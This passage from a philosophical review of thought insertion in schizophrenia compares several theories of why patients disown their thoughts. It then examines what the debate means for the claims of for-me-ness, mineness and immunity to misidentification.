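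Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's evidence comes from people who hear voices without sound. In 2013 they and several colleagues ran an online questionnaire about voices and similar experiences. One respondent said that the voice resembled "another person's thoughts in my head", and another placed theirs "at some kind of border between thinking and hearing". Several compared the experience to telepathy. They conclude that people sometimes describe a single experience both as a voice and as an alien thought, which would be natural if it had features of each.

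These answers are good evidence that such an in-between experience exists, but weaker evidence that Frith's patient had it. The questionnaire was about voices, and neither of these two respondents had a diagnosis of schizophrenia (one had borderline personality disorder and the other major depression).

Humpston and Woodward, in *Soundless voices, silenced selves*, discuss brain scans of patients with schizophrenia in Melbourne and Utrecht, who signalled when they were hearing voices. The Melbourne researchers also played their patients speech from the radio. During the radio speech, the brain network for hearing language became active, and its activity lasted longer when the speech did. During the voices, the researchers found activity only in the network that people use to make a response, such as pressing a button. Humpston and Woodward infer that hallucinated voices are more like thoughts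 than perceptions. Scans can miss brain activity, but the same method did detect the language-hearing network during the radio speech.

If they are right, voices and inserted thoughts resemble each other because many voices are like thoughts. This would support the overlap Ratcliffe and Wilkinson describe, but not their claim that inserted thoughts are like perceptions. They could reply that an experience can seem to come from outside without involving the parts of the brain that process sound.

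*Disembodied Language in Early-Onset Schizophrenia*, a study of young people with psychosis, gives slight evidence against treating thought insertion and hearing voices as the same symptom. Poorer scores on a verbal task were associated with hearing voices but had no significant association with thought insertion. If the two were one experience described in different ways, both should have been associated with poorer scores, though the lack of a significant association does not prove that none exists.

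Ratcliffe and Wilkinson also think the distinction between ownership and agency does not help here. A woman who looks at a chair has an experience of her own, but she does not take the chair to be part of her mind. Frith's patient likewise has his own experience of "Kill God" and takes the words to come from outside. A missing sense of agency does not explain this, since people own their unbidden thoughts too. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson think an account needs to explain why the patient experiences something like a thought in a way that resembles perception.

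Ratcliffe and Wilkinson tentatively attribute the experience of thought insertion to anxiety. Thoughts often take shape gradually. A traveller at an airport may feel that something is wrong, then that she has forgotten something, and finally that her passport is at home. Someone who is used to thoughts such as "you are worthless" may dread the next one while it is still forming. People experience what they dread as something that confronts them, so the thought seems to arrive from outside. They compare this to reading an abusive letter that has no visible text and that the reader cannot put down.

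The proposal explains why voices are often insulting. It also allows for people who expect their voices, whereas Gallagher suggested that inserted thoughts come without anticipation. In Nayani and David's survey, 38% of patients said they could start a voice themselves.

But Ruth, the mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder, also dreads her thought of hurting her child, and she never doubts that it is hers. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson do not claim that anxiety explains every case, and they add that it has this effect mainly in people whose thinking and perceiving already tend to blur. That tendency would then have to explain why Mary disowns her thought and Ruth does not, while anxiety might explain only which of her thoughts Mary disowns. Anxiety does not explain why the man disowned his thought about buying bananas, since its content did not trouble him.

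On this account, the patient has mistaken one kind of state for another, as people do when they think they remember something they are only imagining. Immunity to misidentification allows for such mistakes. The account is also consistent with for-me-ness, because the patient's experience of the words is his own even if the words seem to come from Chris.

Both results depend on what counts as perceiving, which Ratcliffe and Wilkinson leave open. If perception requires information from outside, "Kill God" is still one of the patient's own thoughts, however much it resembles a perception. A critic could then say that the patient is introspecting a conscious thought and denying that it is his, which is how Campbell originally described the case.

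### An experience first and a delusion second

Humpston (2015), in *Soundless Voices and Audible Thoughts*, also thinks that thought and perception blur in psychosis, but she divides the symptom into two stages. In the first, before any reflection, a thought occurs that the person does not feel they produced or own. In the second, they recognise on reflection that an alien thought is in their mind, and they may conclude that Chris put it there. Only this conclusion can be a delusion, so Humpston prefers to speak of delusions "in" thought insertion rather than "of" it.

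Humpston and Broome describe the first stage as a near-sensory experience. They mean that the thoughts have an immediacy for patients that ordinary thoughts lack, not that patients hear them. The delusion then comes as a relief, and it grows firmer as the experiences recur. A standard psychiatric interview, the Schedules for Clinical Assessment in Neuropsychiatry, similarly separates symptoms such as thought insertion from delusions and requires the interviewer to establish the underlying experience first.

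The two stages can diverge. Humpston and Broome mention a user of an online forum who recognised that the experiences were bizarre, yet went on to describe how the government, aliens and chips in the head were sending the thoughts. An account that treated thought insertion simply as a false belief would have trouble explaining someone who holds the belief with such detachment.

Humpston's account helps defenders of immunity and for-me-ness less than Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's does. Defenders can set aside the attribution to Chris, because it belongs to the second stage and goes beyond what introspection provides. But at the first stage, the patient is still conscious of a thought in his own mind and already feels that it is not his, which is the kind of case both claims are about. Humpston and Broome say that patients notice an absence in the way the thought is given to them. If they are right,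 thought insertion is direct evidence against for-me-ness. It threatens the immunity thesis less, at least on Salje's preferred definition.

### Noticing a thought that is not conscious

Billon wants to accept what patients say and keep the principle that conscious thoughts seem to belong to the person who has them. He had rejected explanations based on agency because people own their intrusive thoughts, so he examines the word "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. A person is reflexively aware of a state if they notice it and can report it. The two normally occur together, but Billon thinks they do not in thought insertion.

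1. If a thought is phenomenally conscious, it seems to the person who has it to be their own.
2. People can normally tell whether a current thought seems to be their own, and there is no independent evidence that these patients are worse at it.
3. The patient says that the inserted thought is not his, so it does not seem to him to be his own.
4. So the inserted thought is not phenomenally conscious.

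The obvious difficulty is that the patient also says the thought is in his mind. Billon answers that the patient is describing only how easily he can notice it. A person can get away from a radio by leaving the room, but she cannot get away from her thoughts, and she does not have to go anywhere to find them. The same is true of the ringing in tinnitus, which nobody regards as a thought of their own. Billon also imagines an "inner eye" that constantly informs a person about someone else's thoughts, which would seem to be inside her without seeming to be hers.

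Billon uses an apple to explain the difference. When a woman sees a red apple, she is aware of both the apple and her experience of it. When she looks at a picture of the apple, she is still aware of an apple, but she can tell that the picture is not one of her experiences. An inserted thought is like a picture that has got inside her head. Billon thinks this is why Mellor's patient spoke of a screen and the man in case 68 spoke of a piece of information.

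Other reports fit the theory. Billon cites Josef Parnas and Louis Sass, who described a young patient, Robert, as witnessing his own sensory processes "rather than living them". Some of their patients described their thoughts as having a place or a texture, for example as "dense and encapsulated". The theory also predicts that voices and inserted thoughts differ only in degree, since both would be thoughts or words that the patient notices without living through them. In support, Billon cites a study by Miller in which only 10 of 50 patients said their voices had an auditory quality.

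The theory accounts neatly for Ruth and Mary. Ruth consciously thinks her thought, so it seems to be hers, whereas Mary only notices the thought, so it does not seem to be hers. Billon adds that Mary need not be irrational, because a thought that plainly belongs to somebody but does not seem to be hers will seem to be someone else's.

However, someone who doubts the first step can reverse the argument. If patients' reports are accurate and their inserted thoughts are conscious, then some conscious thoughts do not seem to belong to the person who has them. Billon denies that the thoughts are conscious largely on the basis of the principle he wants to save. The comparisons with screens and pictures give him some independent support, but patients might equally use them to describe a conscious thought that feels foreign.

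Gallagher and Trigg reply that Billon has only redescribed a loss of agency. If Mary comes upon "You're hurting your child" as she would come upon a sentence in a book, they argue, she lacks the sense that she is generating the thought, which is what they mean by the sense of agency.

Billon can agree that Mary lacks a sense of agency. He suggests that the sense of ownership is lost first and that the sense of agency is lost as a result, since the feeling of doing something may be no more than the feeling that the intention behind it is one's own. Gallagher and Trigg's reply also leaves the old problem about Ruth unsolved. They have a good case that Mary lacks a sense of agency even on Billon's theory, but they do not establish that this is why she disowns the thought.

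If Billon is right, thought insertion does not test for-me-ness, because the inserted thought is not a conscious experience. Mary's noticing of the thought is conscious, but she does not disown the noticing. Her report does not test immunity either, because her access to the thought is not introspection, which is Billon's term for the special access people have to their conscious states. She is like a woman who finds a page of her own old diary and thinks her sister wrote it, which is a mistake but not an error of introspection.

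### Simulating an inserted thought

Patel goes further than Billon. Everyone agrees that Chris did not insert anything into the patient's mind. Patel asks why philosophers who reject that part of the patient's report still accept that the thought "Kill God" occurred.

Patel compares thought insertion to dreaming. A man who dreams of running a mile has not run, and Patel holds that a patient may similarly undergo an episode of thought insertion without having the thought. The patient simulates both the thought and its insertion. Patel says little about what simulating involves, except that a person can simulate a state without being in it. He leaves open whether simulating is a kind of imagining, and suggests that the episodes may be like living nightmares.

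Patel considers several reasons for believing that the inserted thought occurs. Patients talk as if they had the thought, but they also talk as if Chris had inserted it. One could reply that the thought is easier to believe in because thoughts, unlike thought inserters, are ordinary. But a man may report that he thought in a dream that blueberries taste good, and Patel denies that any such thought was part of the dream, even though it would have been an ordinary one.

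Another possible reason is that anyone who seems to be thinking something must be thinking it, just as anyone who seems to be in pain is in pain. Patel offers the counterexample of Jill, a novelist who imagines plotting her husband's murder for a book. She becomes so absorbed that she wonders whether she was really plotting it, although she was only imagining doing so.

Patel's positive argument is based on how people report such episodes. Someone who says "I flew through the sky" after a dream has described the dream correctly, even though they did not fly. Elyn Saks knows that houses do not have thoughts, yet she wrote that the ideas belonged to the houses. Patel concludes that she was reporting how things seemed. He thinks it would be odd for a psychiatrist to treat one half of such a report as a fact about the patient's mind and the other half as mere appearance.

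But people often mix fact and appearance. A widow whose husband died a year ago might say, "I was lying in bed, and my husband came and sat beside me," when only the first part is true. One of Patel's main examples also counts against his view. He suggests that Mellor's patient may not really have thought that the garden looked nice, but in her report she treats that thought as her own, and the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews come afterwards.

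A more serious difficulty is that simulating a thought may be a way of having one. Nobody can run in a dream, because running requires moving legs, but thinking requires nothing outside the mind. Jill had no plan to kill her husband, yet the thought of killing him crossed her mind. Likewise, "Kill God" need not express a plan or belief the patient has. If those words crossed his mind during the simulation, it is hard to see what more he would need to count as having had the thought.

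Patel's theory also fits some reports badly. The man who found alien thoughts in his head, but denied that anyone had inserted them, does not seem to be simulating an insertion. Patel would have to say that the man simulates only the presence of someone else's thoughts.

Patel accepts that if there is no thought, we lose a way of imagining what the patient is going through. Kendler and Campbell had argued that explanations like Frith's make strange symptoms easier to understand from the inside. For instance, a healthy person can imagine a friend unexpectedly moving her arm, and so get some idea of a delusion of control. Patel's explanations might involve childhood abuse or changes in brain networks, which don't help us imagine the experience. He answers that doctors can explain a manic episode by inherited risk, stress and lack of sleep without learning what mania is like, and that thought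 insertion should be no different.

That answer is partly fair, but the theory has a second problem. For Patel, an episode about "Kill God" might begin with a thought such as "this is stressful", and there is no reason to expect the two to match. His theory therefore does not explain why the patient's episode contained the words "Kill God". If the theory is right, patients who compare an inserted thought with their own thoughts are also describing something like a dream, so their remarks are not much evidence about how people come to own their thoughts.

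Patel concludes that the reports have no bearing on immunity, since the patient has no thought whose owner he could misidentify. The reports would not count against for-me-ness either, because the simulation is a conscious experience and the patient disowns something within it, as a dreamer may hear a stranger speak in a dream that is still her own. But if simulating "Kill God" does bring the thought to mind, it is again an open question whether the reports bear on immunity or for-me-ness.

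### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Billon calls for controlled interviews about what inserted thoughts are like. An interviewer could ask patients whether they felt a thought coming and whether they dreaded it, which Ratcliffe and Wilkinson would expect to happen often. The interviewer could also ask whether patients were aware of someone thinking or only of a finished thought. If many described the act of thinking itself as alien, that would count against Ratcliffe and Wilkinson.

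An interviewer who wants to know whether an experience is more like a thought or a voice should avoid suggesting either word. Humpston and Woodward cite patients who began to call their thoughts "voices" only after clinicians told them that the thoughts were voices. Parnas (2023), in *Are auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia just "voices" or something different?*, likewise regards hearing voices as difficult to distinguish from related disturbances of thinking.

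Asking people soon after the event would reduce the risk that they have reinterpreted it. *Momentary dynamics of inner speech varieties, auditory verbal hallucinations, and affect* reports a study in which an electronic device prompted 32 patients who heard voices and 34 healthy people to report on their inner speech, voices and mood ten times a day for six days. The patients reported more inner speech than the healthy group, whereas Langdon and her colleagues had found little difference. The patients' voices were stronger when their inner speech was more evaluative, especially if they also felt bad.

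This fits the idea that distress helps make a thought seem alien, but the study was about voices, and an association between mood and voices does not show which came first. Researchers could use the same method to test whether anxiety rises before inserted thoughts. A rise would support Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's explanation, at least for some patients. It would be less informative about the theories of Billon and Patel, which are compatible with anxiety as a trigger.

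Brain scans are unlikely to show soon whether an inserted thought is an ordinary conscious thought. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson do not predict activity in the hearing network for words without sound. Patel points out that Walsh's hypnotised volunteers may only have simulated receiving the engineer's thoughts, and that a real thought and a simulated one might look alike on a brain scan.

Billon's theory is the hardest to test because it depends on whether there is anything it is like to think the inserted thought, as opposed to noticing it. When the woman in case 89 said that the feeling was different, she may have meant that thinking the thought felt different, which would imply that the thought was conscious. Or she may have meant that she had an odd feeling when she noticed it. An interviewer would have to ask her which she meant, and she might not be able to say.

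## Whether inserted thoughts lack for-me-ness

If "Kill God" is an ordinary conscious thought, and Frith's patient is right that it does not seem to be his, then it may be a counterexample to the claim that every experience has for-me-ness. This depends on what "for-me-ness" means, and the claim's defenders and critics have often used the word differently.

Howell and Thompson (2016), who criticize the idea of for-me-ness, introduce it in *Phenomenally Mine* with the example of eating chocolate. There is something it is like to eat chocolate. Some philosophers insist that there is also something it is like for me to eat it, and that this is as real a part of the experience as the taste.

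### What the claim says

In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The two experiences differ in object and type, but there is something it is like for the person to have each one. They believe that every possible experience has this feature.

Zahavi and Kriegel claim that for-me-ness is part of what every experience is like. This is stronger than the claim that every experience occurs in somebody, which could be true even if it made no difference to what experiences are like. A single conscious thought without for-me-ness would refute their stronger claim, though they could still say that some or most experiences have it.

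Zahavi and Kriegel accept David Hume's eighteenth-century report that whenever he looked for himself he found only some perception, such as heat or cold, and never anything that had the perceptions. On their view, there is no inner object to find and no special "I" sensation that occurs alongside the taste of lemon. A woman can learn what the taste of lemon is by noticing what changes when she moves on to mint, while for-me-ness stays the same. It is part of how she experiences the lemon, so it could never occur without some experience of something.

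The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2012 that nobody experiences ownership, because he found neither a distinct "I" quality nor one made up of other sensations. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that he overlooked the option they defend, in which for-me-ness is a constant feature of all experience and not a separate quality. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim hard to check. People notice the hum of a refrigerator when it stops, but on their view for-me-ness, if it exists, never stops. Thought insertion interests both sides partly because it might be a case in which for-me-ness does stop.

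Zahavi and Kriegel do offer one comparison, between blindsight and normal sight. People with blindsight have brain damage that leaves them blind in part of the visual field, yet they can respond correctly to things there. Their brains may register the colour and shape of a lemon that they do not consciously see. A person with normal sight registers the same colour and shape, but they are also present to her, and Zahavi and Kriegel take this presence to someone to be for-me-ness. A critic could reply that the comparison only shows the difference between conscious and unconscious vision, and that the word "me" adds nothing to the description of that difference.

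Zahavi and Kriegel describe for-me-ness in this sense as a minimal level of self-consciousness, far below that of someone on a ten-metre diving board trying to make herself jump. An animal can have it without any idea of itself. A person can also have it without recognising her experiences as her own, so a patient who fails to recognise a thought as his may still have for-me-ness.

### How it differs from immunity

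Immunity to misidentification is a feature of judgements, and for-me-ness is a feature of experiences. A dog's pain might have for-me-ness without the dog making any judgement that could be immune. Even when people make judgements about their experiences, the judgements could lack immunity while the experiences have for-me-ness, or the reverse.

If Campbell is right about Frith's patient, the patient is aware of "Kill God" in the ordinary first-person way but is wrong about whose thought it is. His experience would then have for-me-ness, but his judgement would not be immune. Suppose instead that a man's thoughts had no first-personal character, so that he had to remind himself each time that they must be his. If Coliva is right that nobody can introspect another person's thought, he would never mistake someone else's thought for his own. His judgements would be immune in the sense Salje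 prefers, even though his thoughts lacked for-me-ness.

Zahavi and Kriegel use for-me-ness to explain why people can speak with authority about their conscious states. When a woman says that her arm hurts, people who disbelieve her usually suspect that she is lying, not that she is mistaken. She has no such authority about an unconscious wish that her psychoanalyst has told her about. Zahavi and Kriegel suggest that she has authority about the pain because she lives through it consciously. But this authority concerns which state she is in, whereas immunity concerns whose state it is, so even if for-me-ness explains her authority, it may not explain immunity.

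### Three things that for-me-ness might mean

In *I Me Mine*, Guillot (2016) argues that philosophers have treated three different ideas as one. She uses "for-me-ness" only for a person's special awareness of an experience she is having. For example, a hungry woman is aware of her hunger just because she has it, while a friend needs a clue, such as a rumbling stomach, to realise that she is hungry.

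Guillot uses "me-ness" for a person's awareness of herself in having an experience. A pianist attending to the tune is also continually aware of herself, including her fingers on the keys and her breathing. "Mineness" is a person's awareness that an experience is her own. Someone with toothache may be aware of the ache and also of its being his. Below, the three words have these meanings unless a philosopher under discussion uses them differently.

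Guillot writes the three as relations between a subject, *s*, and an experience, *x*. The table also includes her proposals about inserted thoughts and about depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their experiences or from themselves.

| Notion | What the person is aware of | Form | Inserted thoughts | Depersonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-me-ness | The experience | R₁(*s*, *x*) | Present | Present |
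| Me-ness | Herself | R₂(*s*, *s*) | Present | Absent |
| Mineness | The fact that the experience is hers | R₃(*s*, [R₁(*s*, *x*)]) | Absent | Absent |

The formula for mineness contains the formula for for-me-ness, because mineness is a person's awareness that an experience is present to her. But an experience can be present to her without her being aware that it is. When a woman sees a table, she is aware of the table, and it takes a further argument to show that she must also be aware of herself or of her relation to the table. Guillot thinks the same is true of experiences, so for-me-ness implies neither me-ness nor mineness.

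Zahavi (2005) would close part of this gap by identifying the most basic kind of self with the first-personal way in which experiences appear. If the self just is this feature of experience, then being aware of the feature is being aware of oneself. But Guillot points out that this theory of the self is disputed and needs its own defence. People ordinarily speak as if they have experiences and outlast them, as when they say that a visit to Venice is over but they are still here.

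In one of Guillot's clinical examples, a person with depersonalisation felt so detached from a pain that it was "as if it were somebody else's pain", which suggests a loss of mineness. Another imagined life playing like a film and asked, "Who is watching the film?" Guillot, drawing on Billon's work, takes this to suggest a loss of me-ness as well. In Cotard's syndrome, which she treats as the extreme and delusional form of depersonalisation, patients may say that they are dead, and many avoid the word "I". One patient used the nickname "Madam Zero" instead. Patients with thought insertion, by contrast, still use "I" and "my" normally, so Guillot suggests that they keep me-ness and lose only mineness.

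The contrast between the two conditions is probably less sharp than this. According to *Experiences without for-me-ness* (Henriksen and Parnas, 2019), some patients with schizophrenia also avoid the first person and say "one is" or "it thinks", and others feel that they lack a core or do not fully exist. Some people with inserted thoughts may therefore have lost some me-ness too. This does little harm to Guillot's main point, because she claims only that her description of the patients is coherent. If one can coherently describe a patient whose thought has for-me-ness without mineness, the two are different properties, whatever is true of actual patients.

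Guillot thinks for-me-ness is plausibly present in every conscious experience, as Zahavi and Kriegel say, but she objects that they move from one notion to another without noticing. They observe that someone absorbed in a book can say at once, and without surprise, that she is having an experience of reading. Their explanation, which Guillot finds convincing, is that she was aware of the experience all along. They then add that for-me-ness also underlies the capacity for first-person thought. This is a much stronger claim, because "I am reading" is about the reader as well as the reading. Frith's patient, for example, could report "Kill God" as readily as any other thought, but he would not attribute it to himself.

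### Three critics and a reply

In *Being No One* (2003), Thomas Metzinger argued that patients with thought insertion have conscious thoughts "for which they have no sense of agency or ownership", and concluded that mineness is not a necessary part of conscious experience. Gallagher, like Stephens and Graham, makes the more limited claim that patients lose only the sense of agency.

Defenders of for-me-ness reply with a distinction that Miri Albahari drew in 2006. A person has personal ownership of an experience if she identifies herself as its owner. She has perspectival ownership if the experience appears to her in a way that it can appear to nobody else. According to Henriksen and colleagues, Frith's patient lacks personal ownership of "Kill God" but still has perspectival ownership. They argue that however alien the thought seems, other people cannot inspect it as they could a table or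 chair, so it retains its for-me-ness.

The reply shows that Metzinger's conclusion does not follow if "ownership" means perspectival ownership. But Metzinger described mineness as a quality that people experience, and the patient's thought may lack that quality even though nobody else can inspect it. In Guillot's terms, the thought may lack mineness, as Metzinger says, and still have for-me-ness, as Zahavi says. Zahavi and Kriegel are partly responsible for the misunderstanding, since they write of "the for-me-ness or mineness of experience" as if these were the same.

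Timothy Lane argued in 2012 that hosting a thought is not the same as owning it. A patient hosts the thought "Kill God" because it occurs in his mind and he experiences it from his own perspective, but this does not make it seem his. Albahari's distinction closely matches Lane's, so it hardly counts as a reply to him. Hosting is close to perspectival ownership, and owning in Lane's sense is close to personal ownership. Lane and his opponents therefore agree about much of the case and disagree about which kind of ownership "for-me-ness" refers to.

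Lane's other example is harder to deal with. D.P., a man who had an attack of breathlessness and a racing heart on a long flight, afterwards complained of "double visions". Henriksen and Parnas quote the original case study, which says that he saw objects normally but "did not immediately recognize that he was the one who perceives". He needed a second step to become aware of that. The problem affected his perception of objects but not of his own body or actions, and no specific psychiatric diagnosis fitted him. Scans showed reduced metabolism in several areas of his brain. Lane concluded that, before the second step, D.P.'s experience did not seem to him to be anyone's.

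Henriksen and Parnas answer that D.P.'s experience was present to him and to nobody else, and that it distressed him so much that he sought medical help. They say his difficulty was with personal ownership. However, his distress is poor evidence of what the experience was like at the moment Lane has in mind, before D.P. took the second step and knew that the experience was his. He had already taken that step by the time he went to a doctor.

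D.P.'s case supports Lane better in some ways than that of Frith's patient, because D.P. had no delusion and did not attribute his experience to another person. It is good evidence that someone can consciously see an object without immediately being aware of himself as the one who sees it, which counts against the claim that all experience has mineness. It does not count against for-me-ness as Zahavi and Kriegel define it, because the object was consciously present to D.P. all along.

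Pablo López-Silva accepts more of the defenders' view than Metzinger or Lane does. His *Self Awareness and the Self-Presenting Character of Abnormal Conscious Experience* examines the argument that experiences always have a quality of mineness and that this quality reveals a self within each experience. In a 2017 paper that Henriksen and colleagues discuss, he held that inserted thoughts lose mineness but not for-me-ness, and he took this as prima facie evidence that mineness matters little to consciousness as such.

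Appealing to perspectival ownership cannot refute him, because he already grants that patients have it. If he is right, defenders of a minimal self can no longer argue that we are aware of the self through the mineness of every experience. They have to rely on for-me-ness alone, which leaves them facing Guillot's objection that being aware of an experience is not enough for being aware of a self.

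### What "disturbed" is supposed to mean

Henriksen and colleagues think that schizophrenia alters for-me-ness throughout but does not remove it. They compare for-me-ness to water into which someone has poured red fruit syrup, which colours all of the water but leaves it water. They reject the comparison to an artichoke whose outer leaves are damaged while its heart is intact.

Most of their examples are not of thought insertion. One patient reported looking out "from a retracted point" and seeing the skull at the edge of the visual field. Another described his head as dark except for a spot of light on the left, through which he saw the world and his own thoughts. The thoughts looked like images or film subtitles, as if he were watching television from two metres away. The psychiatrist Mari Nagai described a third patient, who experienced two "I"s when with other people, one who took part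 and one who watched and gave orders. People ordinarily see and think from a point of view that has no size and does not itself appear to them. For the first two patients, this point had acquired a location, and the second saw his own thoughts from a distance.

Henriksen and colleagues describe what these patients lack using a phrase from William James, who wrote that a person's own present thoughts have a "warmth and intimacy". On their account, thought insertion develops as this quality fades.

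1. The patient feels a distance between himself and his thoughts, often years before any psychosis.
2. Certain thoughts seem not to come from him.
3. He becomes increasingly convinced that these thoughts are not his.
4. He comes to believe that someone or something else is producing them.

This sequence explains why many patients are uncertain at first, and why thought insertion so often occurs with other changes in how people experience themselves and the world. It does less to explain why only some thoughts become alien. For Mary, the thought "You're hurting your child" has lost its warmth and intimacy, but she still has ordinary thoughts about the shopping. If the disturbance affects all of her experience, something else must determine which thoughts she disowns.

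It is also unclear what about for-me-ness could be disturbed. If it is only the fact that a thought appears to the patient in a way it can appear to nobody else, it seems to be either present or absent. The man who reads his thoughts like subtitles is still the only person who can read them. If for-me-ness includes warmth and intimacy, it can diminish, but then it might also disappear, and the defenders would need a reason to think that some of it always remains. The comparison with syrup does not supply one, because it assumes that warmth and intimacy are no more essential to for-me-ness than colour is to water.

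Zahavi's position appears to have changed. In the earlier chapter, Zahavi and Kriegel deny that for-me-ness involves the kind of ownership that thought insertion impairs. They even allow that the patients lack nothing and simply have an extra feeling of alienation. In the later paper, Zahavi and his co-authors say that the disturbance affects even perspectival ownership. This takes the patients' reports more seriously, but it gives up the clear distinction between the two kinds of ownership, which had made it easy to reply to Metzinger.

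Much of the evidence for the disturbance comes from an interview called the Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience (EASE). Studies using it have found that such experiences are concentrated in schizophrenia and related disorders. Lane (2020), in *The minimal self hypothesis*, objects to how researchers conduct these interviews. The interviewer may rephrase a patient's answer, which the patient can correct, and together they try to set aside whatever is incidental to the experience. Lane thinks this gives researchers too many chances to shape the data with their own ideas. He says the results might tell us something about the minimal self, but could hardly confirm that it is disturbed and could not show the hypothesis to be false.

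Clinicians have good reason to ask follow-up questions, as the man who rejected the word "inserted" shows. But an interview that works well for finding symptoms may be a poor test of a theory about them. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording patients' first answers word for word and having them rated by people who do not know the theory.

Lane would rather look for the minimal self with brain scans, including scans of people who have lost consciousness and may recover it. He suggests that the self can be present in an unconscious person and may be a precondition for consciousness. If so, scans of unconscious people might detect something on which for-me-ness depends, but not for-me-ness itself, because for-me-ness is supposed to be an aspect of experience.

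### Whether the claim is too thin to be false

The defenders' reply to Metzinger works equally well against any other report of experience without for-me-ness. Some people who take psychedelic drugs describe a complete loss of self. In a 2017 paper, Raphaël Millière quotes one of them as saying, "There existed no one, not even me." Henriksen and Parnas answer that this experience, too, was present only to the person who had it. They also argue that patients could not describe thought insertion if it entirely lacked for-me-ness. By that reasoning, anyone who describes an experience as lacking for-me-ness thereby shows that it had it.

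A critic may well feel that such a claim has become trivial. Lane granted that patients keep a first-person perspective in an utterly trivial sense. He compared it to the way things look nearer or further away, or to the left or right, depending on where a person is, which is a kind of perspective that a security camera also has.

Zahavi and Kriegel agree that this geometrical perspective has nothing to do with for-me-ness. They mean that the experience is present to the patient, whereas nothing is present to a camera. They note that some philosophers deny this. Fred Dretske held that people having an experience are aware only of the world, which would be just the same if they were zombies, beings who behave normally but have no experiences. He accepted the consequence that people have no direct way of knowing that they are not zombies. Zahavi and Kriegel find this incredible. They think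 a person can tell directly that she is seeing a lemon consciously, and can also tell whether she is reflecting on seeing it.

Zahavi and Kriegel also try to show that for-me-ness explains something. Joseph Schear had objected that people can immediately answer many questions, such as whether the world is more than five minutes old, without having been conscious of the answer all along. They reply that people have had plenty of time to learn that, whereas a woman who hears a knock at the door can report her new experience as soon as it begins, which suggests that she was aware of it from the start. Schear could say that she merely has a standing capacity to become aware of her experiences. They answer that a capacity must have a basis, as a vase is fragile because its glass is thin, and that for-me-ness is the basis of this capacity. They add that for-me-ness doesn't need to explain anything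 if nobody can describe experience accurately without it.

These answers show that the claim has content, since Dretske and Prinz reject it, but not that patients' reports could count against it. A claim can be true and important even if no report could refute it, and Coliva's principle about introspection may be another example. But the defenders then have to accept that reports cannot support the claim either. They cannot use thought insertion to show how fundamental for-me-ness is, on the grounds that even these patients have it, if they would have said the same about any patient.

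Henriksen and Parnas concede that much of the debate depends on how each side defines for-me-ness. Maung (2022), in *Thought Insertion and the Minimal Self*, finds an ambiguity in the defenders' own notion. It can refer to the ontological fact that each conscious experience belongs to one first-person subject, or to the phenomenological feature of the subject experiencing it as given to her. Maung thinks that the ontological feature is necessary but the phenomenological one is not. An inserted thought might therefore lack the feeling of being given to the patient, or have it in a disturbed form, and still be that patient's experience alone.

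This is why the standard reply is unsatisfying. Its premises are that the alien thought occurs in the patient's own stream of consciousness and that nobody else has access to it there. These support the ontological claim, but Zahavi and Kriegel want a conclusion about what the experience is like.

Their comparison with blindsight suggests a possible answer between Maung's two options. What a man with blindsight registers about the lemon also occurs only in him, but it is not present to him, whereas a conscious experience of the lemon is, whether or not he also feels that it is his. For-me-ness could be this presence, and inserted thoughts would have it if they are conscious at all. This seems to me the best version of the claim, but it is very close to the claim that conscious experiences are conscious.

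### From patients to everyone else

If patients lack a feeling that their thoughts are their own, one might infer that everyone else has that feeling. Duncan (2017), in *The Self Shows Up in Experience*, uses this inference to argue against Hume that people normally have an inner experience of themselves, over and above their sensations, emotions and thoughts. He claims that this includes an experience of being the author of those thoughts.

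1. A patient with an inserted thought does not experience himself as its author.
2. The best explanation of why he attributes the thought to someone else is that this experience is missing.
3. He would not react to its absence unless it were normally there.
4. So people normally experience themselves as the authors of their thoughts.

Duncan writes that "what's missing is missed only because it's normally not missing." He compares the experience of oneself to the continuous hum of an air conditioner, which people stop noticing, and suggests that Hume could not find this experience for the same reason.

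Zahavi and Kriegel cannot use this argument to support for-me-ness, because they hold that the patients still have it. At most, the argument shows that healthy people have a sense of agency or of mineness.

The argument is weakest in assuming that something is missing from the patient's experience. Parrott (2017) and Sterzer and colleagues proposed instead that inserted thoughts have something extra. Duncan replies that this would make patients' behaviour needlessly complicated. They would have spent their lives attributing thoughts to themselves without relying on any experience of themselves, then suddenly start relying on a strange new feeling, but only for some thoughts and only when deciding who authored them.

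People can follow a single method that allows for exceptions. A bank clerk accepts customers' notes until one feels wrong. She does not need a feeling of genuineness for every good note, and she is still using the same method when she rejects a bad one. Perhaps people likewise treat their thoughts as their own unless a thought seems odd. Mineness would then involve no special feeling, and a patient's reaction to an inserted thought would not be evidence that healthy people have such a feeling.

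Even if patients have lost something, it may not be something that healthy people feel. When the balance organ in a woman's inner ear fails, she feels dizzy, but it does not follow that she felt her balance before. Martin and Pacherie explain thought insertion in a similar way, as the failure of an unconscious process that connects thoughts with their causes. Duncan objects that an unconscious process cannot explain a loss within experience. That is true, but the inner ear example suggests that the patients' loss may not be within experience.

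Duncan also argues that a bare feeling of alienness would not explain why a patient attributes a thought to a particular person, such as Chris. A missing experience of oneself does not explain this either, because the patient could conclude from it only that the author was somebody else. Many patients name nobody, so Duncan is wrong to assume that inserted thoughts always seem to have another author.

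Obsessional thoughts are also a problem for Duncan, because Ruth owns her obsessional thoughts without seeming, in any ordinary sense, to experience herself as their author. Duncan says his argument could survive if patients turned out to lack an experience of themselves in some role other than author. It could, but he would have to say what that role is before anyone could check whether healthy people experience themselves in it.

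Guillot reaches a similar conclusion about healthy people without relying on evidence from patients. When a woman strokes a cat, her experience gives her reason to believe that its fur is silky. It also gives her reason to believe that an experience is occurring, that she exists and that the experience is hers, and she needs no further evidence for any of these. A man with blindsight might learn to form reliable beliefs about objects in his blind area, but he would have to use what he knew about his condition to infer that he was perceiving them. Guillot concludes that the woman's justification comes from what her experience is like, and that ordinary experience therefore has for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness.

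The comparison shows that conscious experience matters to what the woman can justifiably believe, but it shows less clearly that she must feel the experience to be hers. If Coliva is right that any experience a person can introspect is her own, being aware of the experience might entitle the woman to call it hers even if she doesn't feel that it is. The argument would then support for-me-ness but not mineness.

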